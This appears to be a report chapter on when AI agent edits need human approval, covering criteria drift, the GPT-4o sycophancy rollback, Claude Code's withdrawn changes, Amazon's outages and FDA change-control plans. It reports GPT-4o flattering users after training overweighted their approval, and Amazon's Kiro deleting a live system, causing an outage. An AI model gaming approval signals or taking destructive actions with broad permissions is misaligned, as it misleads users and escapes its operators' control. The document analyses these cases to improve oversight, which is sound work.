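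Langfuse recommends human review for "the judgments automation cannot make". As an argument for sign-off, this needs several steps:

1. Whether an edit is an improvement depends on what the people responsible for the agent want from it.
2. The traces, evals and files record only part of what they want.
3. Software cannot work out the rest by itself.
4. People therefore have to supply the rest.
5. They have to do so by approving each edit before it goes live.

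Even if software needs people's help, it may not need their sign-off, because they could help earlier by writing requirements, labelling examples or setting limits. The claim that software "cannot" make certain judgements also combines separate problems: the software may lack information, nobody may have chosen between competing goals, or the decision may carry a risk that only certain people have the authority to accept.

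### When the software lacks information

A trading firm's assistant may not know what its traders mean by "today's exposure" or which database tables are out of date. Verma uses this invented example in *Human judgment in the agent improvement loop* to show how much of a team's knowledge is unwritten. A support agent might also not know that a manager promised a customer an exception over the phone.

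The analyst agent made good use of its records and listed what they lacked, including the company's cash balance and any loans. Someone still had to answer its questions, because even a more intelligent agent could not know about a promise unless someone had recorded it. Once it had those answers, the agent would not need the same person to approve every edit.

Models are less reliable when they have to guess which requirements matter. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on grading criteria, reports an experiment on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. Judges were 27% more accurate on average with criteria written by people than with criteria written by models. The models' criteria tended to cover format and length but omit whether a task was feasible or safe.

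*RubricBench* (2026) illustrates a similar pattern with a request for code that converts every possible database query from one language to another. The human criteria focus on feasibility and logic, while the model's focus on surface form and particular tools. The survey concludes that giving models more computing time cannot close this gap. That conclusion is based on models from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

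Examples help models write better criteria, though extra thinking does not. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models wrote criteria closer to experts' when they first saw expert criteria for similar questions. Randomly chosen examples helped too, but less. Some of the gap between model and expert criteria therefore comes from missing context that a team can provide.

An agent also must look for the information it lacks. *ACCORD* (2026) examined failed runs by GPT-5-mini, a small model, in simulated apps and household tasks. Some agents found the right file but guessed its format instead of opening it. A harness can reduce these failures by requiring the agent to read a file before acting on it.

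### When people have to choose priorities

Two people with the same information can reasonably want different things from the analyst agent. Its developers give it special guidance for questions about net revenue retention. If there is no official figure, it must say so, and it must not estimate one from the ARR schedule unless the user asks. The schedule does allow a rough estimate:

(21.58 + 3.2 − 1.1 − 2.7) / 21.58 = 97%

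This would mean existing customers were paying slightly less than a year earlier, while the sales team's 122% would mean they were paying much more. The estimate is doubtful because the total is unreconciled, but many buyers would want to know about the conflict. A cautious firm might prefer the refusal, while a firm screening 50 companies might prefer a rough number with a warning.

Edits to an agent often involve similar choices between cost, speed, quality and the company's reputation. HALO's stricter citation checker would probably make answers more reliable but slower and more expensive. Anthropic faced such a choice between speed and quality in Claude Code.

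A model can estimate the consequences of each option, perhaps better than an engineer can, and could infer a team's preferences from past decisions. But if the team has never decided how much delay a more reliable answer is worth, there is no preference to infer. Once someone sets a limit, such as allowing answers to take up to 20% longer, software can apply it without asking again.

People may not be able to state such limits in advance, however. This is the best reason for showing them real outputs before release.

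### Criteria that change as people read outputs

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine people who built language model products for a living. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests evaluation criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs and picks the graders that best match the user's grades. The standard task was to check how well an AI had extracted well-known names from 100 tweets.

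Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also had to grade some outputs to work out what their criteria were. The researchers call this *criteria drift*. Participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns.

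Written criteria also hid disagreements. Two participants wanted no hashtags in the output, but for the tweet tag "#Nike", one wanted the AI to leave Nike out altogether and the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave them the same grader, which suited only one of them.

Eight of the nine participants in the study were pleasantly surprised by how well the criteria suggested by GPT-4, which is now outdated, matched what they wanted. In a separate test on product descriptions, criteria chosen by people caught 73% of bad outputs and a fully automated method caught 49%, and both had the same rate of false alarms. But the researchers chose those criteria and graded the outputs themselves, which probably favoured their method. On medical transcripts, both methods caught 33% of bad outputs.

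Nine people working for up to 40 minutes on a task that most of them had not chosen is also limited evidence for a general rule. Some of the drift may have come from people getting to know the task. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since participants were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw. *AI Evals* gives a more practical example, in which a support agent correctly follows a policy of passing refund requests to a person. The team might realise how frustrating customers find this only after reading several conversations.

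People's standards can change even when the outputs do not. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They looked only at models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. That share averaged 17.1% over the period. The same voters became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain the rise.

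In 2024, by contrast, voters' preferences between the two models showed no trend. This favours eval gates that compare a new version with the old one on the same cases. A gate that only checks whether an answer is "acceptable", using labels from a year ago, may be too lenient for today's users. An LLM judge can also become outdated when the cases change, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift. Either problem means a team needs fresh human labels from time to time, which is different from approving every edit.

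### Husain's case against automating early

Husain uses criteria drift to argue that teams should not hand prompt writing to an optimiser too soon. In *Should I stop writing prompts manually in favor of automated tools?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) say that writing a prompt forces people to work out what they want. An optimiser improves performance on a measure that someone has already chosen, so it can fix known failures but not discover new ones. Husain and Shankar think an optimiser can help with the final gains once a team has good evals.

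They now advise reading and annotating at least 30 traces before asking an agent for suggestions. They worry that early suggestions will influence what people notice.

The claim about discovering failures is now weaker than the rest. It still holds for an optimiser that receives only scores, but newer pipelines also read traces. Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, tested an Anthropic product on conversations with an apartment-leasing assistant. The tool found problems with formatting, voice and transfers to human staff, and he calls it the best he has seen for finding problems in one pass.

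He still would not use it yet, mainly because of how it handles approval. It recommended an eval before he had read any conversations. Later it showed total counts of its labels and prompted him to say whether he would have scored any case differently, which he could not answer without seeing the cases. Signing off at that point would have counted as human approval but added almost no human judgement.

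Husain and Shankar teach a paid course on evals, and Shankar led the criteria drift study, so their advice does not independently confirm its findings. They do not oppose automation. In Husain (2026), *Automating Error Analysis*, while a person annotates traces, an agent groups the failures and then chooses which traces the person should read next. This seems a better use of the person and the agent than having the person approve a finished list.

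### Who has the authority to accept a risk

If a future pipeline had all the relevant information, including the firm's priorities, and predicted the effects of edits better than any engineer, there would be little reason to have an engineer check its reasoning. But someone would still have to decide whether the firm should accept the remaining risk.

If the buyer pays eight times ARR, the difference between an ARR of $36.9 million and one of $29.08 million changes the price by about $63 million. A model could estimate the chance that the higher figure is wrong, but that does not authorize it to commit the firm's money. That authority comes from the firm's owners and rules, not from a higher benchmark score.

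Accountability also involves what happens after a mistake. Investors may demand an explanation, compensation or a change of management. A model may explain its decision well, but it has no money to compensate them and no job to lose. A firm could formally delegate the decision to software, but people would then be accountable for having delegated it.

This argument still holds as models improve, but it justifies less human review than its advocates sometimes suppose. A named executive could be accountable for the whole pipeline, including its eval gate and spending limits, without reading each edit. That is probably enough for a small change to the wording of summaries. An edit that creates a new kind of risk is different, because the executive did not agree to that risk when approving the pipeline.

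The approver also needs the right authority. An engineer can judge whether HALO's ledger will work, but the finance lead should decide which revenue figure it contains. Verma recommends that risk and compliance staff help design a trading assistant's automatic checks, and that the firm release the assistant only when everyone with a stake is comfortable with the test results. Amazon ties approval of some changes to seniority. In either arrangement, approval from someone who has not seen the evidence does little to prevent mistakes, even if it establishes who is to blame for them.

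### When a team can trust its eval gate

OpenAI says a team can automate more as it comes to trust its eval gate. In the most automated version, Codex regularly checks for new proposals from HALO and starts implementing them on its own. The example doesn't include a test for when that trust is justified.

The five evals in the example would not justify it. A better gate would run the revised agent on companies that were not in HALO's data, check that totals add up, and include cases where finance's figure is wrong. Like any grader, it would need regular checks against human labels, in this case from experts who had read the underlying files.

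If the gate did well on all of this, engineer approval of routine edits might add little except delay. Without such a gate, an automated loop could have added the unexplained $36.9 million and the unsupported claim about rising burn to the agent's permanent instructions, with five passing tests as evidence for including them.

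## Two updates that passed their tests and were withdrawn: GPT-4o and Claude Code

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after a few days. A year later, Anthropic reversed or repaired three changes to Claude Code, its coding agent. No improvement pipeline proposed these changes. The companies' own staff chose and released them, so they are evidence about tests and sign-off rather than automated edits. Both companies later explained in unusual detail what they had checked before release.

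In ChatGPT's case, OpenAI retrained the model itself, so reviewers had no readable diff and could judge the update only by its scores and by talking to it.

### The GPT-4o release in order

GPT-4o was the model most ChatGPT users talked to at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated it. Staff tried out many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model. They ran safety tests and evals of skills such as maths and coding, and experienced staff spent time chatting with the model. Finally, they ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's.

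For the April update, engineers made many candidates and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one candidate, known inside the company as HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

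Some of the expert testers had doubts. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that HH had felt off to the team. It pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their interests, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the problem specifically enough to write a test for it.

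OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and Anthropic had built an eval for it in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores against the testers' impressions, and it chose to launch the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately about unearned flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, staff tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

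OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the earlier version, GG, was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. A rollback works well for a fault introduced by the latest release, but less well for one that has built up over several.

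The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They don't tie these cases to one version, and HH was live for only a few days.

### How separate improvements may have combined badly

The April update included changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment is that each change looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

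The best-documented change was to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them, and OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

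A simple example with invented numbers shows how two harmless-looking changes can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs count for 20% of the total, the honest reply wins:

honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

A change that raises the share of thumbs to 30% still leaves the honest reply ahead, by 0.71 to 0.69. A second change of the same size raises the share to 40% and puts the flattering reply ahead, by 0.72 to 0.68. An engineer who tested either change alone would have seen the honest reply win. OpenAI's real changes were more varied, and a change to memory would not act in quite the same way, but the example shows why staff also need to test the changes together.

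OpenAI tested the combined model, but its A/B test measured much the same thing as the new training signal. The test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. A model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well on all three. A more independent test might have checked whether ChatGPT still corrected users who were wrong.

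Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this predictor was too easy to exploit. He argues that when training combines several rewards, the model improves on whichever is easiest to raise. This is an informed guess, but it fits the reported finding of OpenAI's teams, after examining HH, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

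Automated pipelines can have the same weakness. Bugbot, for example, learns its rules partly from developers' reactions. If a pipeline uses people's approval both to choose its edits and to check them, it will probably fail to catch bad edits that people like.

### When expert doubts conflict with good scores

Lambert finds the decision to launch understandable. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check and that nearly all looked good. New models often seem odd in ways that testers struggle to describe precisely, and researchers spend their careers learning to trust measurements over hunches. But he also quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's rule that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the company is measuring the wrong thing.

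GPT-4o fits that rule, but one case can't show how often testers are right. OpenAI doesn't say how many earlier updates also felt slightly off to someone and then turned out fine. That number matters a great deal when judging a rule that lets doubts block a launch.

Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, five of which have a serious fault. Its testers have doubts about four of the five faulty updates and 19 of the 95 sound ones. These would be good testers, since they catch 80% of the faults and wrongly suspect only 20% of the sound updates. Even so, only 4 of their 23 doubts, or 17%, would be correct. If every doubt permanently blocked an update, the company would lose 19 sound updates to stop four faulty ones.

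A temporary hold is much easier to defend. If each doubt led to a week of further testing, 19 good updates would arrive a week late, which seems worth it to stop four like HH. The extra week would also give staff time to turn the doubt into a test. For Model Behavior's complaint about over-the-top validation, they could have written conversations in which users propose bad ideas, then compared how often HH and the previous model encouraged them.

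After the rollback, OpenAI promised a process closer to a veto, in which it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch and block launches because of qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Hallucination, deception, reliability and personality would count as possible reasons to block. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evals, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback. OpenAI did not specify who could block a launch, or how strong a doubt would have to be.

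GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

It is much less clear whether the promise about approvals has held. Better evals and training alone could produce a better model, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no launch that OpenAI blocked because of testers' doubts. They do describe renewed commercial pressure. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Lambert had written in May that the people who train model behaviour were not concerned with keeping users hooked.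 That may well be true, but the people who weigh testers' doubts against usage figures have growth targets to meet.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic explained its own withdrawals in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), which traced weeks of complaints to three unrelated changes.

| Change | In effect | Intended benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Answers that users found less intelligent |
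| Clearing old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, faster return to a session | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | Worse coding |

The reasoning effort setting controls how long Claude thinks before it acts. On the high setting, Claude sometimes thought so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's evals indicated that medium effort would make Claude slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Staff thought the trade-off was worthwhile and told users about it in the program.

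Many users disagreed. Anthropic first tried to make the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium, and after further complaints it restored the higher default. The evals had predicted the loss correctly, but staff misjudged how much users would mind, so InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* isn't quite right to count this among the problems that internal evals failed to catch. Asking a sample of users might have prevented the mistake.

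**The caching bug** was an ordinary programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also stores recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. When a session has been idle for a while, the cache expires and the system has to process the whole conversation again. According to InfoQ, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, explained that returning to a very long session could use up a significant share of a customer's allowance.

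To reduce this cost, Anthropic decided to drop old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. If an agent had built up 20 blocks of reasoning before the break, the program should have kept the latest block, discarded the other 19 and let new reasoning accumulate. Instead, it discarded everything except the latest block at every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had started. Because the conversation kept changing, the cache also stopped working properly, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their limits early.

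The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic already ran Code Review, its automated reviewer, on nearly every pull request, and Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes approval as "still a human call". The change therefore had human sign-off. Claude may have written some of the faulty code, but the postmortem doesn't identify an author.

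Several things hid the bug. It involved the interaction of Claude Code, Anthropic's API and the model's reasoning feature, so a reviewer who looked at one set of files would have seen only part of it. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and few tests leave a session idle that long. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

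The length limits were two sentences in the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added them because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy. It tested them internally for several weeks and found no regressions on the evals it ran.

During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evals, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company immediately removed the instruction. Nothing in the instruction's wording suggests that it would make code worse, though a reviewer might have wondered whether 25 words was too tight. Anthropic linked it to worse coding only in combination with other prompt changes.

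### Testing a prompt one line at a time

Anthropic found the drop through *ablation*, which means removing part of a system to see what that part was doing. For a prompt, engineers run the evals with the full text, delete one line, and run them again:

effect of a line = score with the full prompt − score without that line

A positive result means the line helps, and a negative one means it does harm. If the full prompt scores 77% and the prompt without the length limits scores 80%, the limits lower the score by three points. The engineers then put the line back and delete the next one, so a prompt with 100 lines needs 101 sets of runs. A reviewer can see from the results how each line affects the score, which a diff doesn't show, although the method has limitations.

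One possible explanation is chance. If an agent passes about 80% of its tasks, the difference between its scores on two separate samples of 200 tasks typically varies by about four points even when nothing has changed. Using the same tasks both times reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. A three-point drop can therefore be hard to distinguish from chance, and a team that runs many evals will also find some drops that are due to chance alone. Anthropic did not publish the size of its eval, but both models showed the drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

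Ablation can also give misleading results when lines interact. If two lines both contain the instruction to run the tests before finishing, deleting either may change nothing, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that neither is needed. If two lines do harm only in combination, deleting either removes the harm, so each looks like the sole cause. Testing every pair in a 100-line prompt would take another 4,950 sets of runs, which is rarely practical.

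Cherny recommends a rougher method when a new model arrives. According to Vonk (2026), in *Delete your CLAUDE.md every six months*, the team deletes the whole system prompt, uses the product for real work and restores a line only when the model repeatedly makes the same mistake. The Claude Code team cut more than 80% of the system prompt this way when Opus 5 came out. The method is quick and handles duplicated lines better, but it depends on people noticing failures, so it could easily remove a line that prevents a rare and serious one. For instructions about deleting files or handling passwords, the slower method with specially written tests seems safer.

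### An overruled warning and a missed fault

The two companies needed different things from their reviewers. At OpenAI, testers noticed that something was wrong, but the company launched the update anyway. Giving a tester the power to delay the launch might have changed that decision, while adding another tester with the same doubts probably would not have.

That power would not have stopped the caching bug, because Anthropic describes no reviewer who suspected it. Reviewers needed a better chance of spotting it. When Anthropic later ran Code Review on the faulty pull requests with the other relevant code available, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a better model with more context can catch what people and earlier models miss. But this was only one bug, and the staff who chose the test already knew it was there. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms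 the same setup would raise on sound code, which would determine whether engineers kept reading its warnings.

Users found the problems in both cases, but sooner with GPT-4o. That update flattered everyone at once, and the complaints were clear within two days. Claude Code's faults affected different users at different times, so the reports looked inconsistent. When Anthropic began investigating in early March, it could not at first reproduce the problems or easily distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

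Users' records were more informative than general complaints. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't confirm all of her claims, but they fit the causes it found. A company could watch for such a shift in its own traces, even when each run looks plausible.

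### Whether Anthropic's new controls worked

Most of the controls Anthropic announced are changes to testing. Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evals on each model for every system prompt change and continue the line-by-line ablations. A change that might make the agent less intelligent would also go through a soak period, with limited use before wider release, and then a gradual rollout like Nubank's. More staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and Code Review would get access to more of the surrounding code. Engineers would restrict instructions written for one model to that model.

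Only the new tools for reading and auditing prompt changes are mainly for human reviewers, and none of the controls requires another approver. That is a reasonable response to what went wrong. The extra evals address the length limits, and the public version and wider code access address the caching bug. A soak period might have revealed how users felt about lower reasoning effort, if the people trying it resembled ordinary customers.

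Removing the length limits may not have fully solved the problem. InfoQ mentions a user who still found instructions to be brief in the system prompt after Anthropic announced the reversal, and who got better results by counteracting them. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one user's workaround is weak evidence, and Anthropic could have had good reasons to keep other instructions to be concise.

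*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) gives the best later figures. Between June and September, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Claude now writes about 90% of the code. Agents review every pull request, and a program called a classifier sorts them by risk to determine whether each needs approval from no one, one person or two people. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) notes that changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control automated tests always need a person's approval.

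These figures are encouraging for anyone who wants fewer approvals, but they don't show that the April controls worked. The comparison starts in June, after Anthropic had announced those controls, and the models improved over the same summer. The number of reverts can also rise while their share of merges falls. If merges doubled and the share fell by 40%, a team that used to revert 100 changes would now revert 120. A fault also leads to a revert only after someone notices it and traces it to a change, so a slow, intermittent one like the caching bug might not appear in the figures for weeks.

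The team has also tried to improve its automated reviewer. According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into an eval case and rejects any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model that doesn't raise its score. This should help the reviewer catch repeats of known faults. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends end-to-end tests above all, because unit tests can pass while the feature as a whole is broken, but the caching bug passed both unit and end-to-end tests.

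Another of Osmani's recommendations, the property test, might have suited that bug better. An engineer writes a rule that should always hold, and software generates thousands of inputs to look for violations. Here the rule could have been that each idle period clears old reasoning only once. A test that simulated random pauses would probably have found a violation quickly, but someone would first have had to think of the rule.

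paddo, an independent developer, objects that every automated reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude, so they may all miss the same faults. In his own projects, models from other companies carried out 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. He calls the figures rough. The 29 reviews cover only about ten changes, some code was new since Claude's review, and Claude itself judged which findings were real. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong. Still, the objection is a fair one, and Anthropic could test it cheaply by running other companies' models on its collection of past incidents.

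## Two ways to require approval: Amazon's senior sign-off and the FDA's plans agreed in advance

At Anthropic, the risk of a change to Claude Code determines how many people must approve it. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported a blunter rule at Amazon that required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for any AI-assisted change. Amazon denies introducing such a rule.

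The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get future changes approved in advance, rather than one at a time. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes and the tests each must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again.

### Amazon's outages

The earliest of the disputed incidents happened in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding tool, change a live system by itself, according to the Financial Times account summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro deleted the system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. The tool reportedly had an operator's permissions, and nobody had to review what it did.

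Amazon blames the outage on user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions). It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers asked about it. It calls the newspaper's claim of a second such event at AWS entirely false.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Kiro may have made a bad choice, but it could delete a live system only because it had permission to. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion even if a reviewer had missed the danger.

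Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, has described a similar failure, in which an agent asked to upgrade a database keeps trying to delete and recreate it. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Brandwine told The Register that explaining to the agent why this would cause an outage worked much better than just forbidding it. An explanation may well lead to better choices, but the agent can still act against it, so it is safer to withhold permission to delete the database as well.

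Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a single week in March 2026. Internal documents reported by Business Insider and summarised by NDTV give figures for two outages that month. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and the fault caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, an outage of about six hours stopped shoppers from checking out or seeing prices, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders.

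### What the Financial Times reported and what Amazon disputes

Amazon's retail technology managers discussed the outages at their weekly meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that single faults did widespread damage. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times also reported the sign-off rule for junior and mid-level engineers, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents it as already in force. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, traces the rule to an email in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, set out plans for the meeting.

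Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and that someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Whoever removed it may have wanted to hide an embarrassing cause or correct a mistaken one.

In a public statement, Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. It also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

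The bad advice came from an AI tool, so "unrelated" is hard to accept, but an engineer who read the same wiki page without AI could have made the same mistake. The newsletter Last Week in AWS criticises Amazon for having too few safeguards to stop one person with bad information from breaking a live system. This seems fairer than blaming AI, because the missing safeguards would matter wherever the information came from.

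The outages are not good evidence that machine-written code is riskier than human code. If AI helps with 80% of a company's changes, you would expect it to be involved in about 80% of outages even if it had no effect on risk. To measure its effect, Amazon would have to compare the failure rates of AI-assisted and other changes on similar systems. Neither its statement nor the press reports include those rates.

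### The rule that seems to have taken effect

Business Insider reported a broader policy, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. According to NDTV's summary, engineers had to get two people to review their work before making any coding change. They also had to use an internal tool for documentation and approval, and an automated system that applied Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell described the measures as temporary "controlled friction" and promised more durable safeguards, some based on fixed rules and some on AI agents.

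This policy depends on how important the system is, not on whether AI helped with the change. It is consistent with Amazon's denial if Amazon meant only that there were no new requirements specific to AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's position that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. The likeliest explanation is that managers considered an AI-specific rule and adopted one for critical systems instead, but this is an inference because Amazon's statement doesn't mention the reset.

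If so, Amazon chose the better rule, because it is hard to say what counts as an AI-assisted change. The engineer who followed the bad advice may have typed every command by hand, in which case a rule about AI-written code would not have applied. A rule about the checkout system would cover the mistake wherever the idea came from.

Even the broader rule works only if engineers cannot bypass it. According to the internal documents, the change that caused the 5 March outage went live without going through the formal documentation and approval process. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* also lists bypassed authorisation among the causes of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. To prevent this, the deployment software has to refuse any change without a recorded approval, which is close to what AWS advises its own customers to do with agents.

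The reset should have ended in June 2026, but no results appear to be public. A fall in outages would not show that the second reviewer helped, because Amazon introduced the automated checks at the same time. Amazon also began the reset after an unusually bad week, so the following months would probably have been better anyway.

The number of reviews alone would be weak evidence. It would be more useful to know how many serious faults second reviewers found and how many hours they spent finding them. In an October memo to engineers, Amazon's engineering leaders call counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" as measures of performance (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). They prefer to judge work by its long-term outcomes, though they admit that these are slow to appear and hard to isolate.

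### How the FDA approves changes in advance

A company often has to submit evidence to the FDA before selling a medical device in the United States, and a significant change to the device can require another submission. This process suits a hip implant better than software that its maker could improve every month. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA review some of those improvements before the company makes them.

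The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts for the plan. Suppose a company sells software that marks suspected bleeding on adults' brain scans. It expects to retrain the model regularly and to support a second brand of scanner. Its plan might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Part of the plan | What it covers | Example |
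|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the company intends to make | Retrain the model on new adult scans; accept scans from the second brand |
| Modification protocol | How the company will develop, test and release each change | Use 1,000 scans the model has never seen; release only if it finds at least 95% of bleeds and wrongly flags at most 10% of healthy scans |
| Impact assessment | The effects of the changes, including their risks | More false alarms could delay care for other patients; the two changes might interact |

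The FDA reviews the plan as part of the submission for the device. The company can then make the changes the plan describes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

Suppose the test set contains 200 scans with bleeding and 800 without. One retrained model finds 192 of the bleeds (96%) and wrongly flags 64 of the other scans (8%), so the company can release it. Another finds 196 bleeds but wrongly flags 96 scans (12%). The company can't release this second model under the plan, although some doctors might prefer it. To release it, the company would have to argue to the FDA that finding four more bleeds is worth 32 more false alarms.

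The approval therefore covers a range of possible devices. RegDesk, a regulatory information company, quotes a description of the plan as setting a "range of FDA-authorized specifications" around the original device. That wording comes from a 2023 draft, but Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the final version, issued in late 2024, allowed nearly the same kinds of modification and required nearly the same parts. The final version (FDA, 2024) also recommends that the protocol keep the device safe and effective for every intended patient group, so a good average would not be enough if the retrained model became worse at reading older patients' scans.

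### Which changes need a new submission

A plan can cover only changes that are specific enough to test, and RegDesk notes that their number should be limited so that the FDA can review them properly. For example, a reviewer could assess "retrain the same model on new adult scans and apply these thresholds", but "improve accuracy" would be too vague.

The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists changes that generally don't belong in a plan, including a different intended use, new groups of patients, a new operating principle, and fixes for safety problems or recalls. A plan for the brain-scan software would therefore not cover extending it to children or having it recommend treatment. The list appears to come from a 2024 draft for all kinds of medical devices, so the rules for AI devices may differ in detail.

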